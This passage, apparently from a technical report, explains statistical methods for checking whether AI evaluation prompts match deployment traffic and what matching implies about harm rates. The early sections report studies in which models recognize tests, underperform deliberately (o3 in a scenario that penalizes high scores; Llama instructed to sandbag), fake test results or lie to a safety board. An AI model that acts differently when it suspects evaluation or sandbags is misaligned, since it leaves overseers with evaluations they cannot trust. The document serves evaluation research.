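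Results from one model may not apply to the next. Li and colleagues tested 12 judges on 746 transcripts and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. In an experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary audits had a win rate of 66 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 but 3 percent with the more capable Opus 4.7. That gap is large, though each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts also differed. A developer that validates an evaluation with its current model should repeat the check with the model it is about to release.

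All these tests also rely on the assumption that the judge answers honestly, which Li and colleagues note nobody has tested. A model could hide its ability to recognize tests by answering at random. An analyst with access to the model's hidden states can probe them without requiring the model to answer a question.

### Recognition without a change in behavior

High detection rates are strong evidence that Q and P differ, but they do not show that the evaluation gives the wrong harm rate. The file name solution.py made the evaluation prompts in the earlier example easy to recognize, but if the model had faked test results equally often with and without that file name, the evaluation would still have given the right rate.

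Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes capabilities training that its model o3 received before any safety training. Over that training, the share of alignment-evaluation samples in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Yet in a scenario that tested whether o3 would lie to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. OpenAI also cites earlier experiments in which this awareness did affect how often o3 misbehaved.

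Recognizing a test does not necessarily improve a model's behavior. In one OpenAI scenario, the model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. A model may also recognize a test but guess wrongly what the graders want.

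More realistic audits give mixed results too. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks when they made the audits more realistic. But the judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs, so the model may have continued to suspect a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement increased concerning behavior in three models and reduced it in GPT-5.5. They traced the changes largely to the audits' subtler requests and reduced pressure. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of models recognizing a test.

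Nguyen and colleagues tried to directly change a model's awareness of being tested. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Shifting its hidden states along the directions that their probes used to separate tests from deployment recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy, while adding text about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent. The internal difference that best identified a test apparently had little influence on the behavior. Because the researchers had told the model to underperform, the experiment doesn't show how often models do so without being told.

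A developer can test whether a cue affects the model's behavior by changing the cue and keeping the task the same. For example, it could run each coding task twice, once with the file named solution.py and once with a name that a user might choose, and compare how often the model fakes its results.

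## Differences a test is likely to miss

Changing one cue at a time works only for cues the developer already suspects. To find other differences, the developer needs a general two-sample test with enough power to detect them. Power depends on the kind of difference as well as the amount of data, and differences in rare kinds of request are among the hardest to detect.

### The power of a classifier test

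Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for the power of a classifier test. Let n be the total number of held-out inputs, and let 1/2 + δ be the classifier's expected accuracy. Then

power ≈ Φ((δ√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − δ²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5 percent level.

The term δ√n is the signal. It is proportional to the classifier's advantage over guessing but grows only with the square root of the sample size, so a classifier with half the advantage needs four times as much data. The signal has to exceed the threshold z/2, which comes from the case where Q and P are the same. Each guess is then a coin toss, and the accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The denominator is the standard deviation of a single guess when the classifier has an advantage, and it stays close to 1/2 unless the classifier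 is very accurate.

A test on 1,000 held-out inputs has 94 percent power to detect a difference when the classifier's expected accuracy is 55 percent, but only 60 percent power when it is 53 percent.

### A rare new kind of request

Suppose deployment traffic P matches the evaluation distribution Q except for a share ε of requests of a new kind, such as attempts to misuse a tool that didn't exist when the developer wrote the evaluation. Then P = (1 − ε)Q + εN, where N is the distribution of the new requests and doesn't overlap with Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is ε. *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (Inouzhe, 2026) describes this distance as the share of each population with no counterpart in the other.

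The best possible classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 + ε/2, so δ is ε/2. Solving the formula for 80 percent power gives n ≈ 6.2/ε² when ε is small. The test therefore needs about 62,000 held-out inputs if the new requests make up 1 percent of traffic, and about 6.2 million if they make up 0.1 percent. These figures don't include the data for training the classifier.

A test that counts one category needs far less data, provided the analyst names the category in advance. Suppose the category never appears in the evaluation sample and appears k times in a traffic sample of the same size. If Q and P were the same, the probability that all k fall on the traffic side would be about 1/2ᵏ. This is 0.0625 for four requests and 0.031 for five, so the analyst needs five to reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level. If the category makes up 1 percent of traffic, the counting test needs about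 670 inputs from each side to have an 80 percent chance of seeing at least five such requests, while the classifier test needs 31,000. For a share of 0.1 percent, the figures are 6,700 and 3.1 million.

Counting also needs only a fairly small sample when the analyst checks a list of categories. With 20 named categories, the analyst can divide the significance threshold by 20 to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. This raises the required number of requests in a category from five to nine, and the sample size for a category with a 1 percent share from 670 to about 1,140 per side.

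But a person or an automated labeler has to recognize the category, and labeling mistakes make a rare category harder to detect. Suppose a labeler finds every request in the category but also wrongly flags 1 percent of other inputs. The analyst then needs about 1,900 inputs per side to detect a 1 percent share and about 130,000 to detect a 0.1 percent share, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

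### Why the classifier test needs so much more data

In the formula, most of the noise comes from ordinary inputs, whose source the classifier can only guess. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) shows that an analyst can sometimes avoid this noise. A perfect classifier would label every ordinary input "evaluation" and only the new requests "traffic". The analyst could then compare the share labeled "traffic" in each sample, which would be zero for evaluation and about ε for traffic. The paper proves that the required sample size then grows like 1/ε, as it does for counting. The figure of 62,000 therefore depends on the classifier guessing at random on ordinary inputs, and general tests don't always need that much data.

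Real classifiers fall between these extremes, and the result can depend on the cutoff for labeling an input. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution with 12 features, and another 10,000 from the same distribution with 1 percent shifted points mixed in. They classified both samples using a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which they had trained on separate data. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 4,879 points in the clean sample and 4,850 in the mixed one, for a p-value of 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 13 and 75, and the p-value fell to 0.0009.

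As with kernel bandwidths, trying many cutoffs and reporting the best one produces too many false positives. Michel and Näf's method corrects for this search and gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. In this example, the bound was 0.0022, while the true distance was just under 0.01.

The random forest also had about 100 shifted points to learn from. If a new kind of request made up 0.1 percent of traffic, 10,000 training inputs from it would contain only about ten examples, and the classifier would have to find what those ten had in common among hundreds of embedding features.

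The size of the evaluation set limits what any test can detect. Suppose a developer has 520 evaluation prompts and unlimited traffic, and a category that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic is missing from Q. Even if Q and P were identical, 520 prompts would contain no example of the category 59.4 percent of the time. Its absence is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and no test at the 5 percent level can have more than 8.4 percent power (0.05/0.594) to detect that difference. *LOTTERY* (2026) develops learned tests for cases where the smaller sample contains only a handful of inputs, but the same limit applies to them.

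Counting tests avoid much of the difficulty of finding rare requests, but they can completely miss a category that nobody named. Particle physicists face the same trade-off when searching for new particles. *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests* (Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers trained to recognize a predicted signal with classifiers trained only to separate observed data from known background. On simulated Higgs boson data, the general tests had power competitive with the targeted ones when the prediction was right, and much higher power when the signal was unexpected. A developer has reason to use both kinds of test, since a list of dangerous categories will never be complete.

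### Many features and many directions

Adding features to a representation can reveal differences that fewer features would miss, but it also adds noise. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, studied this effect by holding the true difference fixed while increasing the number of features. In one example, both samples come from normal distributions with independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The only difference between the distributions is that the mean of one feature is shifted by 1.

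If two distributions differ in only one of d features, the average squared distance between two points is 2d when they come from the same distribution and 2d + 1 when they come from different ones. These averages are 2 and 3 with one feature, and 2,000 and 2,001 with 1,000 features. With 1,000 features, the squared distance for a single pair has a standard deviation of about 89. A Gaussian kernel uses only the distances between points, so the one informative feature has very little effect on the result.

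Reddi and colleagues calculate that the MMD² in this example shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d when the analyst sets the bandwidth by the median heuristic, and exponentially in d when the bandwidth is much smaller. In their simulations, power fell as d grew at every bandwidth they tried. This is because the same estimation error matters more when the MMD² is much closer to zero. Some people had expected power not to fall because the estimation error doesn't grow with d.

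A better test can reduce this loss but not eliminate it. Ramdas and colleagues give a formula for the best power any test can guarantee when the means of two such normal distributions differ by a given amount in an unknown direction. For 4,096 features, the size of a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula implies that 80 percent power requires about 46,000 inputs from each side. An analyst who knew the direction of the shift could test that direction alone with about 1,240 from each side.

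Testing each feature separately works well when the shift is concentrated in one feature, but it can miss a shift spread evenly over all of them. If the whole shift falls on one feature, separate tests have 80 percent power with about 5,100 inputs per side, even after dividing the significance threshold by 4,096. A test on all the features combined would have only 9 percent power with the same data. If the shift is spread evenly, the combined test has 80 percent power with 46,000 inputs per side, while the separate tests have 13 percent.

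Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that every test faces a trade-off of this kind. Consider a set of differences that are at right angles to one another, such as shifts in separate independent features. Let K measure how easy each one is to detect, so that a test designed for that difference alone would have power Φ(K − z). For any single test at significance level α, Janssen's result implies that

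Σ(power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1),

where the sum runs over all the differences in the set.

If a specialized test would have 80 percent power against each difference, K is 2.49 and the right side is about 23 at the 5 percent level. Each difference that a test detects with 80 percent power accounts for 0.75², or 0.5625, of that total, so the test can reach 80 percent power against at most 40 of them. A test with equal power in 4,096 directions could have at most 12.5 percent power in each. More data makes smaller differences detectable, but for a given K the limit is the same at every sample size. Janssen advises statisticians to learn which differences a test has the most power against and to choose one suited to the differences that matter for the problem.

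### Ways to raise power

Learned features raise a test's power by using part of the data to find features likely to reveal a difference. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial samples that each form nine clusters in the same places. In one sample the clusters are round, while in the other each is stretched differently. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere, so it needs many points to detect the difference. A deep kernel can adapt to the shape of each cluster. An evaluation could differ from traffic in a similar way if it covered the same topics but contained different kinds of request within each one.

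Combining kernels is less flexible, but it leaves less to learn. An analyst could add together one kernel for topic, another for wording and a third for format. The MMD² for the combined kernel is the sum of the three separate values, so a difference in any of them contributes to the result. However, kernels that don't respond to the difference still add noise. The analyst can use the training data to weight the kernels by the same criterion that Liu and colleagues use to train deep kernels. They prove that, with enough data, this criterion selects the best kernel from a given family, including families of weighted combinations.

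Comparing the samples within each topic can help even more with rare requests. Suppose a new kind of request makes up 1 percent of all traffic, but all of it falls within a topic that makes up 5 percent. It then makes up 20 percent of that topic, and the power formula requires only about 150 held-out inputs from the topic instead of 62,000. If the analyst tests 20 topics and divides the significance threshold by 20, the number rises to about 330 for each topic. The developer needs enough traffic and evaluation prompts in each topic, but doesn't need to know what the new requests are. These comparisons ignore differences in how common the topics are, so the analyst should test the mix of topics separately.

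### Planting known differences

Formulas for power assume normal distributions, independent inputs and ideal classifiers. A developer can measure power directly by planting a known difference in real traffic and checking how often the test detects it.

The analyst draws two samples from the same traffic, matching the sizes of the real evaluation and deployment samples. The first stands in for the evaluation set and the second for deployment. The analyst removes any requests of a chosen kind from both samples, then replaces a share ε of the inputs in the second with requests of that kind. The analyst then runs the entire test, including any training, and records whether it rejects the null hypothesis. Repeating this with fresh samples estimates the test's power at that share. With 500 repetitions, an estimate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The minimum detectable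 difference is the smallest share that the test detects in at least 80 percent of repetitions.

Chakravarti and colleagues used this approach for their physics tests, mixing Higgs boson events into background data in shares from 1 to 15 percent. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly evaluated tests of whether a company is serving the model it advertises. They replaced varying shares of a model's responses with responses from a compressed version and plotted each test's power against the share replaced. A developer could publish the same kind of curve for a test that compares evaluation inputs with deployment inputs.

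The analyst should also run the procedure with nothing planted, as Chakravarti and colleagues did, because high power is not useful if the test also rejects too often when there is no difference. *ASK-NN* (2026) presents a two-sample test for text and uses it to compare embeddings of human and machine-written text. With a threshold from large-sample theory, the test's false positive rate could differ from the intended one. Setting the threshold by shuffling the labels kept the rate close to the intended level and preserved strong power. The planted requests should also come in realistic clusters, because real traffic contains clusters of related messages.

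The requests a developer chooses to plant can determine the result. Gretton and colleagues found only a slow loss of power in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues point out that this experiment shifted the mean of every feature, so the total difference grew as features were added. A developer could similarly make a weak test look powerful by planting requests in a different language. The developer should choose several kinds of difference before seeing any results, including subtle ones such as a change in the required file name. Real user requests are best to plant. If the developer has to use synthetic ones, the test may detect their writing style instead of their subject. The developer can check for this by planting harmless requests from the same generator.

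Each result applies only to the kind of difference the developer planted. Inouzhe proves that, without further assumptions, data can't give an informative upper limit on the total variation distance, so no set of planted examples can rule out every other difference. The report should therefore give a minimum detectable share for each kind of difference. For example, a developer might report 80 percent power to detect missing malware requests if they made up at least 2 percent of traffic, but the same power to detect a change in file name only if it affected at least 15 percent.

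## Testing for similarity instead of difference

Suppose a developer plants known differences in real traffic and finds that its test detects a particular one 80 percent of the time. If the test then gives a p-value of 0.4 on the real evaluation set, the developer can't conclude that the evaluation inputs match deployment traffic. A developer who treated every nonsignificant result as a match would approve 20 percent of the evaluation sets that had that difference, because the test would miss it.

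### Too little data and too much

Two papers from 2026 found no significant difference between real and artificial data, but both sets of researchers declined to call the data equivalent. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents 2,526 bibliography entries for testing tools that detect made-up citations. The researchers built most of the faulty entries themselves, for example by altering real ones. To check whether these errors resemble those in published papers, they ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on nine types of error and found no significant difference for six.

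However, each type had only about 5 to 20 real examples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each sample that falls at or below each value, and its statistic is the largest gap between those shares. Even with unlimited constructed entries, the gap has to exceed about 0.56 to be significant with 5 real examples, and about 0.29 with 20. Kim and colleagues therefore write that the result is not evidence of equivalence and call for an equivalence test on a much larger set of real citations.

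In the other study, *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026), a judge labeled 30 real and 30 artificial student course reviews as real or artificial, one at a time. In the final round the judge was right 26 times out of 60, or 43.3 percent, which does not differ significantly from guessing (p = 0.37). The researchers had set in advance an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points on either side of 50 percent. They did not claim equivalence because the 95 percent confidence interval for the judge's accuracy ran from 31.6 to 55.9 percent, and its lower end was well below the 40 percent limit.

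The judge labeled 56 of the 60 reviews real, including every artificial one, so all 26 of its correct answers were on real reviews. A judge that always answered "real" would score 50 percent on an equal mix, however much the artificial reviews differed from the real ones. An equivalence test on a judge's accuracy is therefore informative only if the judge can detect differences that the analyst has planted.

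Large samples create the opposite problem. OpenAI's detector labeled 5.38 percent of about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, and 5.12 percent of about 224,000 replayed ones. The standard test for two proportions gives

z = (0.0538 − 0.0512) / √(0.0527 × 0.9473 × (1/300,000 + 1/224,000)) ≈ 4.2,

where 0.0527 is the share in the two samples combined. If the trajectories are independent and the true rates are equal, a difference this large would arise about three times in 100,000. An ordinary test therefore rejects equality. Yet the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs only from 0.14 to 0.38 percentage points. If OpenAI had decided beforehand that differences of less than one point were negligible, it could have concluded that the rates were equivalent.

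The trajectories are probably not fully independent, since one user can supply several. A design effect above about 4.5 would make the difference nonsignificant, but widening the interval beyond one point would require a design effect of about 37. The evidence that the difference is small is therefore much more robust than the evidence that it exists.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let Δ be the difference between the two rates and θ the equivalence margin, the largest difference that the analyst will accept as negligible. The hypotheses are

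H₀: |Δ| ≥ θ against H₁: |Δ| < θ.

Rejecting this null hypothesis is evidence that the rates are similar. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test has the null hypothesis that Δ is at least θ, and the other that Δ is at most −θ. The analyst runs each at the 5 percent level and declares equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses. With a one-point margin, OpenAI's observed difference of 0.26 points is 11.9 standard errors below the upper limit and 20.3 above the lower one, both well over the 1.645 that each test requires.

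The analyst doesn't have to correct for running two tests. Δ cannot be both above θ and below −θ, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. A false declaration of equivalence requires rejecting the true one, which has a probability of at most 5 percent. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −θ and θ.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model changes its performance, points out that TOST can show equivalence only if the sample is large enough. Suppose half the inputs on each side have some feature, and the margin is 10 percentage points. With fewer than about 136 inputs per side, the confidence interval extends past the margin even if the two samples have identical shares, so the analyst cannot show equivalence. An 80 percent chance of showing equivalence requires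 about 430 inputs per side if the true difference is zero, and about 1,240 if it is 5 points. By the same method, Aperstein and Apartsin would have needed about 214 questions if their judge was guessing, and nearly 1,400 if its true accuracy was 43.3 percent.

Ignoring clusters of related inputs is more dangerous in an equivalence test than in an ordinary test, because it leads to false findings of similarity rather than difference. If the true difference equals the margin and the design effect is 3.4, an analyst who ignores the clusters will declare equivalence about 19 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, avoids this problem by resampling whole clusters to calculate standard errors.

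Pairing observations can reduce the data needed. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a paired TOST that compares scores for the same passage under two conditions, so differences between passages don't add noise. A developer that replays conversations could similarly compare each replay with its original.

TOST tests one number at a time. To show that 20 topics all have similar shares in Q and P, the analyst can run 20 equivalence tests and require every one to pass. This needs no correction for multiple testing, but it has little power. If each test has an 80 percent chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is about 1 percent.

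### Kernel tests of equivalence

Xing Liu and Axel Gandy extend equivalence testing to whole distributions in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. Their null hypothesis for two samples is that the MMD, the kernel distance between Q and P, is at least θ. They contrast this with robust tests, where the null hypothesis is that the distance is at most θ. A robust test rejects only if the distance is clearly larger than θ, which avoids rejections over trivial differences. But because its null hypothesis is that the distributions are close, failing to reject is not evidence that they are.

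Liu and Gandy offer two versions of their test. The first, called the normal version, builds on earlier work by Chen and colleagues. It subtracts θ² from the estimated MMD², divides by an estimate of the standard error, and declares equivalence if the result is below −1.645. This relies on the error in the estimated MMD² being roughly normal, which holds in large samples when Q and P differ by a fixed amount but is a poor approximation when they are nearly the same.

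A case with two topics shows why. With the same-topic kernel, the estimated MMD² is twice the square of the observed difference in share. If the true difference is δ and the sampling error is e, that square is

(δ + e)² = δ² + 2δe + e².

When δ is much larger than e, the term 2δe accounts for nearly all the error, and it is as likely to be positive as negative. When δ is small, e² matters too, and it can't be negative, so the error is lopsided. The estimated standard error is also unreliable. It is proportional to the observed difference, so when that difference happens to be close to zero, the estimate looks more precise than it is.

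Both problems matter most when θ is small, because the test has to control its error rate for distributions that lie exactly θ apart. When the true difference in the two-topic case equals the margin, the normal version gives a false finding of equivalence about 14 percent of the time if the margin is twice the standard error of the difference in shares, and about 6.5 percent of the time if it is ten times the standard error. A developer is therefore most likely to reach a false conclusion of similarity when it tests a strong claim on a modest sample.

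The second version uses bootstrapping, which estimates sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the data. The analyst draws a new sample from the evaluation inputs, with replacement and of the same size, and calculates its MMD from the original evaluation sample. The analyst does the same with the traffic sample and adds the two distances. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these sums is a number η. The test declares equivalence if

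estimated MMD + η < θ.

This works because the MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from Q to P is at most the sum of three distances: from Q to its sample, from that sample to P's sample, and from P's sample to P. If Q and P are at least θ apart, the test can pass only if the first and last of these distances add up to more than η, which happens about 5 percent of the time in large samples.

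The bootstrap version allows for the worst case, in which sampling error in both samples makes Q and P look as close as possible, so it has less power than the normal version. Liu and Gandy compared the two on images of handwritten digits, using one sample of ones and another that mixed ones and threes. Near the margin, the normal version falsely indicated equivalence too often, while the bootstrap version controlled its error rate and still had useful power when the share of threes was small. The bootstrap version is the better choice for safety claims because falsely declaring similarity is worse than failing to detect it.

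### Where the margin comes from

The result of any equivalence test depends heavily on the margin θ, and what an MMD margin means depends on the kernel. In the three-topic example, a large enough sample would pass with a margin of 0.1 and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10, but fail with a bandwidth of 1. The analyst should therefore fix the kernel and bandwidth along with the margin. The median heuristic, which Liu and Gandy use in their experiments, sets the bandwidth from the data, so the same margin can mean different things in different comparisons.

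They also propose calculating the margin from the sample. The analyst chooses a power, such as 80 percent, and finds the smallest θ that guarantees it when Q and P are identical. For the bootstrap version, this is the 95th percentile of the summed distances plus the 80th percentile. The table gives approximate results for the same-topic kernel when both samples come from the traffic in the three-topic example. The last column shows each margin as a shift in the evaluation set from coding to health.

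| Inputs from each side | Margin (MMD) | Equivalent shift from coding to health |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 28 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 3 percentage points |

With 100 inputs from each side, a developer could pass the test and claim equivalence, but the claim would allow an evaluation set with 38 percent health questions instead of 10 percent. The margin shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, so a real shift of 3 percentage points would usually pass with 100 inputs and almost always fail with 10,000. This method therefore has both faults of testing for exact equality, because its margin depends on what the sample can detect and not on how much difference would be safe.

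Liu and Gandy write that the margin should cover the differences the user will tolerate, and that regulations sometimes determine it in clinical trials. No comparable rule exists for the inputs to AI evaluations, but researchers in nearby fields have justified their margins in other ways. The translation study uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 percentage points to match the tolerance its designers had already allowed when defining difficulty levels. All 12 models tested for equivalence performed equivalently in the two languages by this standard, although an ordinary test found significant differences for four of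 them.

An analyst can also avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this, partly because its more than 11,000 paired trials would make even a trivial effect statistically significant. For OpenAI's detection rates, the smallest margin is 0.26 + 1.645 × 0.062, or about 0.36 percentage points. This margin gives the same information as a confidence interval, and readers can compare it with whatever margin they consider acceptable. Unlike with a margin calculated for power, the analyst reports it as a measurement and doesn't use it to declare equivalence.

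For rare events, the analyst must also decide whether to set the margin as a difference or a ratio. OpenAI measured two other signs of evaluation awareness in real and replayed conversations. The ratios and intervals below are calculated from the published rates, assuming the trajectories are independent.

| Measure | Real | Replayed | Difference | Ratio (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the trajectory an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 0.26 points | 1.05 (1.03 to 1.07) |
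| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.044 points | 1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0.011 points | 2.6 (1.7 to 3.9) |

All three measures fall within a one-point margin, but this is uninformative for the last two because any two rates below 1 percent differ by less than one point. With a margin of a factor of two, the first two measures would pass and the third would fail. A ratio is usually better for misbehavior because misbehavior can be very rare. Williams and colleagues found rates in GPT-5.4's traffic as low as 3.7 per 100,000 responses, for unsafe self-harm content, and they care mainly about large multiplicative errors for the same reason.

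A developer could also base the margin on how much traffic ordinarily varies from week to week, but that margin would be too wide if the harm rate already changes by an unacceptable amount between weeks. To connect the margin to safety, the developer has to choose a tolerable error in the harm rate and then work out what difference in inputs would keep the error within that limit. This often gives a much smaller margin than any of those above.

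### The price of tolerance

Showing that two distributions are close can take far more data than finding a difference. Inouzhe proved that, without further assumptions, no amount of data gives an informative upper limit on the total variation distance between them. A limit is possible if the analyst sorts all inputs into k fixed categories and compares only the share of inputs in each, but the data needed increase with k.

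Suppose the developer wants to show that the distance between Q and P is less than ε₂. The two will never match exactly, so the test should also be likely to pass whenever the distance is no more than a smaller amount, ε₁. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows how the required sample size depends on k, ε₁ and ε₂. It first assumes that one distribution is known, which is approximately true of P for a developer with an enormous archive of logs.

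If ε₁ is zero, the test only has to distinguish an exact match from a distance of at least ε₂, and the required number of evaluation inputs is of order √k for a fixed ε₂. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number is of order k/log k. For 10,000 categories, √k is 100 and k/log k is about 1,090, using natural logarithms. The gap grows with the number of categories, and for a million the figures are 1,000 and about 72,000. These figures omit constant factors and the effect of ε₂, so a developer could not use them as sample sizes.

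The birthday problem, in which a small group is likely to include two people who share a birthday, explains why √k inputs can be enough to test for an exact match. Suppose traffic is spread evenly over 10,000 categories, while the evaluation set is spread evenly over only half of them. A sample of 400 evaluation inputs will contain about 16 pairs from the same category, compared with about 8 if the evaluation matched the traffic. The analyst can detect this difference even though the sample leaves most categories empty.

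Counting matching pairs fails once the test has to allow small differences. If the evaluation set matched the traffic except for an extra 3 percent of inputs in one category, the distance would be 0.03, but the expected number of matching pairs would be about 80. The evaluation set that omits half the categories has a distance of 0.5 and produces far fewer matching pairs. An analyst could spot and exclude one overrepresented category, but Canonne and colleagues construct harder cases, in which close and far distributions produce nearly the same statistical patterns until the sample is large.

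For the cases in between, their result is that the sample size is of order

√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) × max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²},

up to a factor of log k. The first term is the cost of testing for an exact match, and the second is the cost of tolerance. That cost depends on ε₁/ε₂² and not, as one might expect, on ε₁/ε₂. The table applies their lower and upper bounds to 10,000 categories with ε₂ = 0.1, again without constant factors.

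| Distance that should usually pass (ε₁) | ε₁/ε₂² | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 37,000 | 260,000 |

A tolerance of 0.01 adds little to the number of samples required, while one of 0.05 could multiply it by as much as 26. If the developer has only a sample of traffic, P is unknown too. The number of samples needed to test for an exact match then rises to order k^(2/3) for a fixed ε₂, or about 464 for 10,000 categories, but the number added by tolerance stays the same.

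Using fewer categories avoids most of the extra sampling that tolerance requires. With 20 categories, √k is about 4.5 and k/log k is about 6.7. But even if those 20 categories are equally common, the mix in a sample of 520 prompts will differ from the true mix by a total variation distance of about 0.08 on average, through chance alone. With 10,000 equally common categories, the distance would be at least 0.948, because at least 9,480 categories would be empty. A developer with an evaluation set of this size can therefore hope to show similarity only across broad topics.

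## What matching inputs imply about harm rates

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only after the twentieth message of a conversation, and does so in every reply from then on. Evaluation prompts are mostly single messages, so conversations that long might make up one in 100,000 draws from Q. On a companionship app, where people return to the same conversation for weeks, they might make up 90 percent of P. A set of 520 evaluation prompts would have a 99.5 percent chance of containing no long conversations, in which case the developer would record no harm, even though 90 percent of the model's replies in use would be dangerous.

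Kaur uses the general form of this example to prove that a clean evaluation alone can't limit harm in deployment. Let A be a set of inputs on which the model is always harmful, and suppose it is harmless on all others. The harm rate is then Q(A) in evaluation and P(A) in deployment, and Q(A) can be close to 0 while P(A) is close to 1. A limit on the distance between Q and P rules this out.

### The total variation bound

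The harm rates under P and Q can differ by at most the total variation distance. As before, h(x) is the probability that the model's output on input x is harmful. The difference between the rates is

E_P[h] − E_Q[h] = Σ h(x)[P(x) − Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Terms for inputs that are less common in P than in Q are negative or zero, so dropping them can only increase the sum. In the remaining terms h(x) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can only increase the sum again. What remains is P(A) − Q(A), where A is the set of inputs that are more common in P, and this equals the total variation distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, so

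|E_P[h] − E_Q[h]| ≤ TV(P, Q).

No smaller limit holds for every model, because a model that is always harmful on A and never harmful elsewhere reaches it exactly.

Suppose a developer has certified a distance of at most 1 percent and knows that the harm rate under Q is exactly zero. The harm rate in use could still be as high as 1 percent, which is 1,000 times the developer's target if that target is 1 in 100,000.

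A 1 percent limit is weak compared with measured rates. The most common misbehavior that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic was presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise. It occurred at a rate of 322 per 100,000 responses, or about 0.3 percent. The rate of unsafe self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000, which could rise a hundredfold and still be well under 1 percent.

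To guarantee a rate of 1 in 100,000 through this bound, the developer would need a distance of at most 0.00001. Even detecting a difference that small could take about 62 billion held-out inputs, according to the power formula for classifier tests. The distance must also be between the inputs themselves, not just between their topics or other features.

### Which inputs become more common

The bound covers the worst case, and most differences between Q and P do less damage. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, study models that make predictions from tables of data. They show that the change in error rate depends only on how a shift changes the frequency of inputs that the model gets wrong. For harm rates, their formula becomes

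E_P[h] − E_Q[h] = E_Q[(r − 1)h],

where r(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the number of times more common an input is in deployment than in the evaluation. The formula requires every input that occurs in P to have some chance of occurring in Q.

For example, suppose a model always responds harmfully to questions about medication doses, which make up 2 percent of Q, and never responds harmfully to anything else. Its harm rate on Q is 2 percent. If P has 1 percentage point more medication questions than Q and 1 point fewer chess questions, the harm rate on P is 3 percent. If P has 1 point fewer medication questions and 1 point more chess questions, the rate is 1 percent. If P has 1 point more cooking questions and 1 point fewer chess questions, the rate is 2 percent, the same as on Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.01 in all three cases.

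In one of the paper's datasets, the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. Testing the model on women changes the inputs but doesn't reduce its accuracy. The researchers suggest this is because fewer women in the data have high incomes, so a default prediction of "low income" is right more often. They also derive a total variation bound, but it is twice as large as the one above. The extra factor of two comes from adding the inputs that became more common to those that became less common, although these affect the error rate in opposite directions.

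A condition based on the same formula would be more useful for rare harms. If no input is more than c times as common in P as in Q, then E_P[h] is at most c times E_Q[h]. With c = 2, a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 under Q guarantees a rate of at most 2 in 100,000 under P. In the chatbot example, long conversations are 90,000 times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, so c would have to be at least 90,000. But a developer can't verify the condition from samples alone, because a rare kind of request may not appear in either sample.

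### The kernel version

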